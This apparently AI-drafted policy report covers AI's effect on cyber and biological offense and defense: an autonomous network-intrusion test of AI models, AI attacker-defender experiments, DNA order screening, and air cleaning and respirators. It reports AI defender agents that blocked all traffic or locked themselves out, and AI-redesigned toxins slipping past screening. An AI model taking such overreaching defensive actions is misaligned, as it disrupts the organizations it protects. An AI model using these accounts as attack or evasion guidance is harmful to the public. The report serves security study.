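Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that defenders can use their advantage yet. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can and that attacks will probably grow as a result (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One reason is that defenders have more to lose from AI mistakes. A hospital whose defensive AI crashes its own server suffers the kind of disruption an attack could cause, while an attacker whose AI crashes a server loses one target.

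The researcher Andrew Lohn concluded in 2025 that AI will probably lead to "a larger number of more complex products to defend", though it could also help engineers design products with fewer flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which discusses his analysis, concentrates on organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses. Wealthier firms will pay a great deal to stay at the frontier of security. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), defenders with privileged access to frontier AI could gain the advantage by automating patching, detection and response, but trailing organizations and states may fall further behind. Defense could therefore improve on average while small hospitals and towns become less safe.

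The first evidence from real attacks fits this worry. In early November 2026 the NCSC's leaders pointed to record numbers of software fixes, including more than a thousand in one month for the Linux kernel, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of software flaws (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Mosk likewise found that attackers used no more of the Glasswing firms' flaws than before.

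Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, although other cheap models were available too. Frontier AI that finds unknown flaws does little for organizations that have left known ones open, and these victims needed basic security more than a better model.

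### The December 2026 network test

Attacking AI, meanwhile, has advanced quickly. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network so far. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its design. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no route planted by the designers for the attacker to find.

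AISI gave three OpenAI models a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research area, and no further help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

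Several features of the test made the models' work easier. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking. A configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have. One Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked fixes from September 2026 onward. Above all, no security team was watching the network for signs of attack, so the test measures how well the models attack a fixed defense and provides little evidence about the balance between the two sides. In other ways the result is a low estimate, because AISI did not try human guidance or larger budgets, and AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling".

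The security of real products still stops the same models in many cases. In Irregular's tests on actual software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty class (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

The attack's low price could also help defenders. For a few hundred dollars, a company could run such an attack on its own network every week and fix the weaknesses the model exploited. But it would need a model that will carry out the attack. OpenAI tightened the public version's safeguards before launch and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, so many small organizations cannot run the test at full strength. Criminals will not need approval once an open-weight model is equally capable. If the four-to-seven-month delay measured for earlier models holds, that will happen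 between March and June 2027, and perhaps sooner, because GPT-6 Astra is older than GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Tests in which defenders respond

A few research groups have let AI agents attack and defend the same systems at once. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams. Each team had an identical vulnerable machine to protect and 15 minutes to break into the other's. Both teams used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for attack and defense, giving 46 results for each role.

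| Result | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attackers broke in | 28.3% |
| Defenders fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defenders fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defenders also kept every intruder out | 15.2% |

Defenders have a statistically significant lead over attackers under the loosest standard for a successful defense. The difference is not significant under the two stricter standards, though with so few matches a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The ranking depends on the standard, and a hospital would have to use one of the strict ones.

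*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) used larger networks and a stronger attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, and counted how many hidden markers ("flags") it captured in an hour. On a six-machine network with no defender, the attacker took all six flags. With one AI defender on a single important machine, it went around that machine and took four. With a defender on every machine, or one defender controlling them all, it took none. On a 30-machine network, a lone defender made almost no difference, while full coverage cut the attacker's total from 20 flags to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe's half-built wall seems to apply here, since even a good defender gave little protection when it was in the wrong place.

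The defenders got a perfect score on the larger network, but they blocked so much traffic that they made every server unreachable, which would have shut down a real company. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) gives similar evidence from 134 simulated attacks. The agent that best limited the attacker's damage also did the most harm through its own defensive actions, and a less drastic agent had the best overall score.

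Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then ran tests on two professional training networks, giving the defender full knowledge of the network and a 30-minute head start. On a simulated company network with no defender, the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines in about four hours. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, it took over six machines in 12 hours. It still gained control of the network because the defender had changed the passwords but overlooked a system from which the attacker could recover them. On a network representing a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defender detected the attacker within 32 minutes and lost nothing.

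The second result is a little weaker than it looks. The researchers stopped the defended run after about seven hours, while the undefended attacker needed roughly 48 hours over five sessions to win. Both were single runs, and researchers at Alias Robotics, which builds security AI, led both studies.

The team also tested a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender against Opus 4.6. It matched the larger model on the simple networks and on the healthcare network, where strong existing passwords provided most of the protection. On the company network, it locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender. This is a warning for organizations that lag behind the frontier, because the defender's head start and map of the network did not make up for its weaker model there.

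None of these experiments directly tested the hopeful argument by giving the defender a clearly stronger model than a capable attacker had. AISI said earlier in 2026 that it was building harder evaluations with active defenses (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). A useful evaluation would pit last year's attacking model against this year's defending one, count any service the defender breaks as a loss, and repeat the test on a badly maintained network.

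### Why biology may differ

Even if stronger defending AI can protect software from cheaper attacking AI, it may not be able to protect people from engineered pathogens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study suggests that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

Defending people against pathogens is slower than defending software, where engineers can fix a program once and send the fix to every copy. A stronger AI might design a vaccine in hours, but companies would still have to test and manufacture it, and health workers would have to give it to billions of people, some of whom would refuse. Greater AI ability shortens only the design step. A vaccine also usually protects against one pathogen, so an attacker who can choose among many will choose one that has no vaccine. In the flaws model, *f* is therefore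 low and rises slowly for biological attacks.

Cyberattacks and pandemics also differ in how their damage grows. If defenders stop 99 of 100 attempts to hack hospitals, one hospital suffers, and it can restore its files from backups. If they stop 99 of 100 attempts to release a pandemic pathogen, the pathogen from the remaining attempt can still spread around the world by itself, and the deaths it causes can't be undone.

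Clean air and good masks work against most airborne diseases, whichever one the attacker picks, much as a memory-safe programming language removes a whole class of software flaws. A biological attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which gives others a chance to intervene. For example, a company that makes DNA can refuse an order no matter how good the customer's AI is.

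## Screening DNA orders as a chokepoint

AI is making it easier to get the information needed to produce a pathogen, so governments and AI companies have turned their attention to the physical material. They have focused on companies that make DNA to order, because these companies can check the customer and the design before making anything dangerous.

### What a DNA supplier checks

DNA and RNA, together called nucleic acids, store genetic instructions as a sequence of chemical units. Biologists can send a sequence to a company and receive the physical molecule by mail, a routine service in medical research. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material, which showed that the service could also help someone produce a pathogen. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces today's safeguards back to that experiment.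 By the mid-2000s, private companies had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flag "sequences of concern". It also verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to order. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

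Screening both the DNA sequence and the customer partly makes up for mistakes in either check. The supplier may turn away a stranger with no connection to a laboratory even if the software misses a dangerous design, and the software may flag an order from a criminal who poses convincingly as a researcher.

DNA synthesis is a natural place to check because it is where digital designs become physical instructions, as Wheeler, Horvitz and colleagues put it in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Turning that DNA into a pathogen takes laboratory work that beginners find difficult, which is a second barrier.

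### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

AI also helps beginners do well on such tests. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues recruited ten people without a science background to answer written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 people with technical training to do longer tasks that involved programming. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, according to a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). They also outperformed experts on some tasks. The groups were small, and none of the tasks involved lab work.

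Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether help from AI carries over to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. All of them had the internet, and 77, chosen at random, also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

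The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI |
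|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Keeping cells alive, actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, five without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but probably not with a very large one.

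AI users did get further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they took about six fewer days to succeed at keeping cells alive. But the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and a novice may not know enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique.

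The organizers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA, so nobody had to get an order past a supplier's screening. Even so, 94% failed. Lack of skill was a high barrier for novices in 2025 even when they had the materials.

That barrier may already be lower. The strongest models in the trial are more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and recognize bad answers. It also reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert at several laboratory-design tasks and at a test of evading screening.

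The Forecasting Research Institute's companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Active Site's estimate for 2025 is well below fivefold. The same forecasters had wrongly expected AI to more than double the completion rate in the original trial, so their view of outbreaks is also uncertain.

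Even after the trial, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their companies would bear little of the cost of screening, but executives of American DNA manufacturers also signed, asking for rules on their own business. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of AI models for risks that include biological weapons.

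### One cycle of attack and repair

Screening software works best when a threat resembles something in its database. AI protein design tools can rewrite a sequence in ways intended to preserve the protein's function, which raised the possibility that the software would miss the rewritten version.

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested the idea with the protein designer David Baker. They used AI to produce altered versions of a toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At a workshop that month, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute the paper. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* dates their technical report to 27 October 2023.

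A larger group of researchers and companies then measured the gap and published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the first report, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., 2025). According to Microsoft's summary of the study, thousands of variants had slipped through undetected. The group deployed updated software and found that it greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to still work.

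This resembles the repair of a software flaw, with two differences. First, the protein design tools were already open source, so defenders never had exclusive access to them. They had to keep the weakness secret because they couldn't rely on restricted access, as they did with Mythos Preview. Second, the update could spread faster than a Firefox update because it had to reach only the companies that screen DNA, not every user. However, it does nothing at a supplier that doesn't screen.

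The two years are an upper limit on the repair time, because suppliers may have had the new software long before the public heard about it. Even a much shorter time may be too slow now. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn that many current screening systems may be inadequate without further updates. They cite pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds biosecurity projects and helped pay for Active Site's trial.

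Future updates will also have to solve the harder problem of predicting which entirely new proteins would be dangerous. One expert called this a significant challenge in reactions to the *Science* study collected by the Science Media Centre. A database of known threats is not enough for this. Screeners would need software that estimates what a protein does, and nobody can safely check such estimates by making large numbers of toxins.

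### The rules in December 2026

Until recently, no country legally required all DNA suppliers to screen orders. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found no such law in mid-2026. Some companies screened voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. California required screening only for its state university system.

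The United States came closest to requiring screening, by attaching conditions to research money. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attested to their own screening. Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides for sequences of concern, with changes due on 13 October 2026, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

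On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, which put it on hold. The replacement was due in about three months but took 18. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to the White House science office to ask whether it was considering tighter rules and whether it needed more authority from Congress (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

The White House finally issued its *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes the main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

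- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also test suppliers and their software with realistic attacks, instead of relying on each company's word as before. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

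The government will phase in these duties over 340 days, so they will not all apply until October 2027. That is 29 months after Trump's order and a year after the old framework's changes were due.

Other governments are further behind. The British government published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), but compliance is voluntary, as the minister Lord Vallance confirmed to Parliament in February 2026. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August ministers were considering a law that might require laboratories to verify that their customers are legitimate and to tell the authorities about suspicious orders.

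The European Commission found that member states' screening rules were "divergent or absent". On 16 December 2025, it proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening and reporting throughout the EU. PharmaSource's *The European Biotech Act Explained* estimated that the act would receive final adoption in late 2026 or 2027 and begin to apply in 2027 or 2028.

| Place | Legal duty to screen | Next step |
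|---|---|---|
| United States | Only for suppliers of federally funded life scientists, being phased in | Full force in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | None, voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Ministers considering a law |
| European Union | No EU-wide duty | Biotech Act, to apply in 2027 or 2028 |
| China | None found in mid-2026 | No date known |

American rules may still influence Chinese and European companies. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that suppliers anywhere who want to sell in the United States will have a commercial reason to adopt American standards. That incentive is weaker for companies that sell mainly in their own countries.

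### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

The American policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves both covered and uncovered customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

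Two bipartisan bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them early in 2027 into a single law that covers every supplier and manufacturer, whoever the buyer is. A law would also be harder to undo than the present policy, which any later president can revise.

Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, are harder to supervise than suppliers. The new policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), points out that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

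Older machines become a bigger problem the longer there is no rule, because each unregulated machine sold today may work for years. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their strategy and write that, as far as they can tell, "not a single person works on this full-time". Staffing this work would be cheap compared with most defenses in this field, since a few engineers and lawyers could work out how to update old machines or pay their owners to replace them.

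Gronvall also worries that the focus on synthetic DNA leaves other sources of dangerous material unguarded. Sentinel Bio has started a program on some of them, including stocks of live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories. The last two could supply skill as well as material. If a customer can pay an automated laboratory to do the difficult steps, the poor manual skill that stopped most of Active Site's participants is no longer a barrier, so the laboratory has to check its customers.

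### How long screening could hold

Cheaper AI does not weaken DNA screening in the same way it weakens a compute cap, because an attacker still needs the DNA. Screening becomes less effective when AI-designed sequences evade the screening software, when people can make DNA on their own machines instead of ordering it, or when a large share of suppliers does not screen orders.

If open-weight models trail the frontier in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, anyone will be able to download the equivalent of November's best models several months before the new American rules are in full force. Nobody has shown that the same delay applies to biology, but the rules will probably take full effect after the AI help they are meant to guard against is available. Until then, there will still be some protection because many suppliers already screen orders.

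Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order, a customer who picks a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. If a refusal has no further consequence, three independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.72³). If the first refusal leads the police to intervene and prevent further attempts, the chance stays at 28%.

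The attempts would not really be independent, because suppliers that use the same software will miss the same designs. This makes a single gap more serious and a single update more valuable. The arithmetic still shows why reporting suspicious orders matters about as much as refusing them. Monrad and colleagues are working on ways to pass signs of misuse to law enforcement, which they see as an increasingly crucial complement to refusals.

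Screening and the difficulty of laboratory work will together probably remain a serious obstacle for novices over the next few years. Laboratory work is less of an obstacle for people with biological training, so screening matters more for them, and it already has gaps. Any date for when screening will stop being effective would be a guess. Monrad and colleagues have spent years promoting screening, but they accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped and that they might then shift their money elsewhere.

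Requiring every supplier to screen orders would do the most to prolong the value of screening, and it looks affordable. In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite a British analysis that found each £1 spent on screening brought about £3.50 of security benefit. They expect broadly similar results in the United States, partly because free screening software has cut the cost of compliance. The benefit depends on guesses about how likely an attack is, but the cost is easier to estimate.

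Screening software also needs regular testing, since the 2023 gap was found only because a few researchers went looking for it. NIST now has that job, but the policy makes its work "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University, also quoted by 王, says that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. If its tests start late, the first list of verified screeners could be based on tests against the previous year's AI.

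Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic whether it began in nature or in a laboratory.

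## Detection, air cleaning, masks and vaccines against an engineered pandemic

Screening can stop an order for dangerous DNA, but not a pathogen that is already spreading. Researchers therefore look for defenses that work against any pathogen, no matter who released it. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Esvelt (2022) put these defenses into a plan. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to start a pandemic on their own.

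### Esvelt's plan

Delay covers DNA screening, a treaty against experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses, and liability for catastrophic accidents. These measures give governments time to build systems for detection and defense. Detection means noticing any new pathogen early, and defense means preventing people from catching it.

Kevin Esvelt trusts medicine less than most pandemic planners do, because he thinks that even a vaccine designed in a day would reach people too late. He would first protect the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare, because a society can survive a long outbreak if they keep working.

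He also separates active defenses, such as masks, from passive ones, such as cleaner air, which need no effort from the people they protect. A frightening disease would persuade people to wear masks, but one that seemed mild might not. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, head of biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours that Covid-19 was dangerous enough to kill many people but perhaps not enough to make the public do whatever it took to stop it.

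There may be little time to respond to an engineered pandemic. In a crude model where infections double every three days, one case becomes 8.6 billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. This exaggerates the speed, because real outbreaks slow down as they run out of people to infect. But Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe 100 days after scientists sequenced it.

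### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

Health agencies usually test for pathogens they already know, using PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until a machine can measure it. PCR is cheap and sensitive but misses any pathogen the tester did not look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. It has been slower and more expensive than PCR, though its cost has come down, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026).

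Every pandemic grows exponentially at some stage, so Esvelt proposes having computers look for genetic fragments whose numbers are rising that way, even if nobody recognizes them. This matters most for a pathogen that spreads long before it causes symptoms, like an airborne HIV, because doctors would see no unusual illness until much of the world was infected. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a project built to catch such "stealth" pathogens, works mainly with wastewater because one sample covers a whole city.

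*The Four Pillars*, a plan from Snyder-Beattie's team, sets a target for detection. *The Four Pillars* calls for the world to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people would have caught it, which at a three-day doubling time means finding it when about 0.1% of people have been infected. The warning before half the population is infected is roughly

*W* = *d* · log₂(0.5/*p*),

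where *d* is the doubling time and *p* the share infected at detection. With *d* = 3 days and *p* = 0.1%, *W* is 27 days. A network ten times as sensitive would add only ten days. For a pathogen that doubled every month, the same improvement would add more than three months, so better detection helps most against slow, quiet threats.

Esvelt estimated that the United States could sequence wastewater from all 328 of its ports of entry for under $1 billion a year, and that a basic global system at air hubs might cost tens of millions. Snyder-Beattie's team estimated that a good first version would cost less than about $100 million a year and hoped to have it by the end of 2027.

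The existing network is much sparser than either plan proposes. CASPER, an American coalition that sequences wastewater without choosing targets in advance, collected 1,206 samples at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). That is about 45 samples per site. Daily sampling, which Esvelt recommended, would have produced about 730 at a site running for the whole period.

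Detecting a virus in airplane wastewater can depend less on whom a system samples than on how much genetic material from other microbes obscures the virus, so sampling more travelers may not be enough (McLaren 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, combined data from four sequencing studies with infection records for a range of human viruses, so that planners can estimate how much sequencing it would take to detect each one. Recognizing engineered pathogens in the data is still a research problem, and the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity has invited proposals to work on it.

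How quickly detection improves therefore depends on budgets and laboratory methods, and AI can help with the methods by sorting sequences. Snyder-Beattie's team expects AI to favor defenders in detection, because checking whether a sequence is dangerous should be easier than designing a dangerous one. But an alarm is useful only if officials believe it and have supplies such as masks or vaccines to distribute.

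### Cleaning indoor air

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light all reduce the amount of live virus in a room. Engineers measure ventilation and filtration in air changes per hour, the number of times in an hour that a system replaces or cleans a room's whole volume of air. If a sick person keeps breathing out virus and the air mixes well, the amount of virus in the air settles at a level inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. Aircraft have more than 20 air changes per hour while their ventilation runs, and Esvelt cites evidence that passengers were considerably safer from Covid-19 there than in other indoor spaces.

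Filters have done worse in trials than in laboratories. A British trial compared 48 care homes given air purifiers with high-efficiency (HEPA) filters to 47 homes without them. More than 1,100 residents took part between 2021 and 2024, and the purifiers did not reduce winter respiratory infections. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports serious objections to the trial. The researchers counted a home as compliant if its purifiers ran at least 20% of the time, and staff mostly kept them on the quietest setting. Two outside scientists calculated that the purifiers provided one or two air changes an hour, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five.

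Suppose a room already gets one air change an hour and the purifier adds 1.5. By the formula, virus levels fall by 60% while the purifier runs, but by only 12% on average if it runs a fifth of the time. Five extra air changes an hour around the clock would cut them by 83%. The trial is good evidence of what happens when busy care homes receive noisy purifiers, but weak evidence about the effects of clean air.

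Germicidal ultraviolet light avoids the noise, but conventional lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers point them at the air near the ceiling. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, tested such lamps in the common areas of care homes for older Australians. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) gives a main result of 3.81 infections per zone in each six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, a difference too small to count as an effect. A later analysis that pooled all the cycles found 0.32 fewer infections a week. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) emphasizes that second result, which deserves less weight because the comparison was added after the main one.

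Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC), with wavelengths of roughly 200 to 230 nanometers, hardly penetrates the outer layers of skin and eyes, so lamps can shine it into occupied rooms. According to *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-Term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections*, the registry entry for a randomized trial, preliminary data suggest that a dose within safety limits inactivates more than 95% of airborne H1N1 flu virus and 90% of human coronaviruses in eight minutes. The entry also says research on far-UVC in care homes is limited. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?*, a summary of work by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, estimates that germicidal ultraviolet light of all kinds reduces airborne spread by 30–75%, but stresses that its effect in real buildings is uncertain.

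Limits on skin exposure restrict how fast ultraviolet lamps can clean the air. In 2022 one expert body allowed 478 millijoules per square centimeter of skin a day and another allowed only 23, so lamps could work about twenty times as fast under the first limit. Determining which limit is right takes long studies of people and animals, and AI has not shortened them.

Esvelt put the cost of covering 100 square meters with far-UVC lamps at $10,000 to $20,000 a year. He also estimated that common infections cost the United States about $300 billion a year, or $2,000 per worker, and expected employers to pay for lamps that prevented enough of these infections. If ten people work in those 100 square meters, their infections cost about $20,000 a year, so the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of them to pay for themselves. Prices have dropped since, but a reader commenting on *Contra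 Binder on Far-UVC and Filtration* calculated that a single lamp in Nigeria still costs between 9 and 46 times the monthly minimum wage.

In October 2026, hospitals were still arranging tests of ceiling-level ultraviolet. That month the Coalition for Community and Healthcare Acquired Infection Reduction (CHAIR) announced letters of intent for trials in Winnipeg and British Columbia, in *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026). The US government is spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). Even if the trials succeed, owners would have to fit the equipment into millions of existing buildings, and few will hurry unless building rules or insurers require it.

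Snyder-Beattie's team suggests vapors such as triethylene glycol as a cheaper emergency measure. These vapors seem to kill pathogens in air and on surfaces and appear very safe to breathe, though researchers would need to confirm both points before an emergency. American factories already make enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously.

### Respirators for the people who must go to work

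A respirator filters the air its wearer breathes. Its protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside, so a factor of 100 means 1% of particles get through. The figures below come from *The Four Pillars*.

| Type | Protection factor | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
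| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 |

Esvelt wanted a comfortable powered respirator that protects even untrained wearers, but nobody had yet developed an affordable one. Snyder-Beattie's team chose the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters, because factories already make it. One set of filters lasts six months, and the mask can be stored for at least ten years. Using one disposable N95 a day for six months would cost $90 to $180 per worker, more than the reusable mask.

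If everyone wears a mask that filters air in both directions, the protection factors multiply, so two people with a factor of 100 each get a combined factor of 10,000. The team thinks this might block transmission of any disease that passes between people. It is less confident about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize, because these could persist in soil and dust, where masks would not contain them.

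This protection depends on wearing the mask consistently. Someone who wears it for 95% of the time spent near infected people still breathes 5% of the air unfiltered, which cuts the effective protection factor from 100 to about 17. At 99%, it is about 50. Workers would also need safe places with clean air to eat and sleep, when they can't wear masks.

Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to keep the country running range from 12 to 45 million. Forty million masks at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The team's target is 30 million masks for under $500 million by the end of 2027, or less than $17 each, which relies on bulk buying to lower the price.

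Governments have stockpiled masks for an emergency shorter than a pandemic. The US national stockpile held 540 million N95s in 2022, enough to give about 50 million essential workers one a day for some ten days (Federation of American Scientists, *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed a first purchase of 200,000 reusable masks for about $10 million, which would cover 0.4% of those workers. The center was still arguing for the purchase a year later in *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025).

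No scientific problem is holding up respirator stockpiles, so AI has little to speed up. Most of the delay in deployment is the time it takes to persuade a finance ministry. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* estimates that a campaign to win a commitment from a single government would take two to three years, and factories and warehouses would come after that.

### What took the time in 2020

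Designing a Covid-19 vaccine was quick. The table gives the timeline for Moderna's vaccine, one of the first two that the United States authorized, starting from the publication of the virus's genome.

| Step | Dates | Days |
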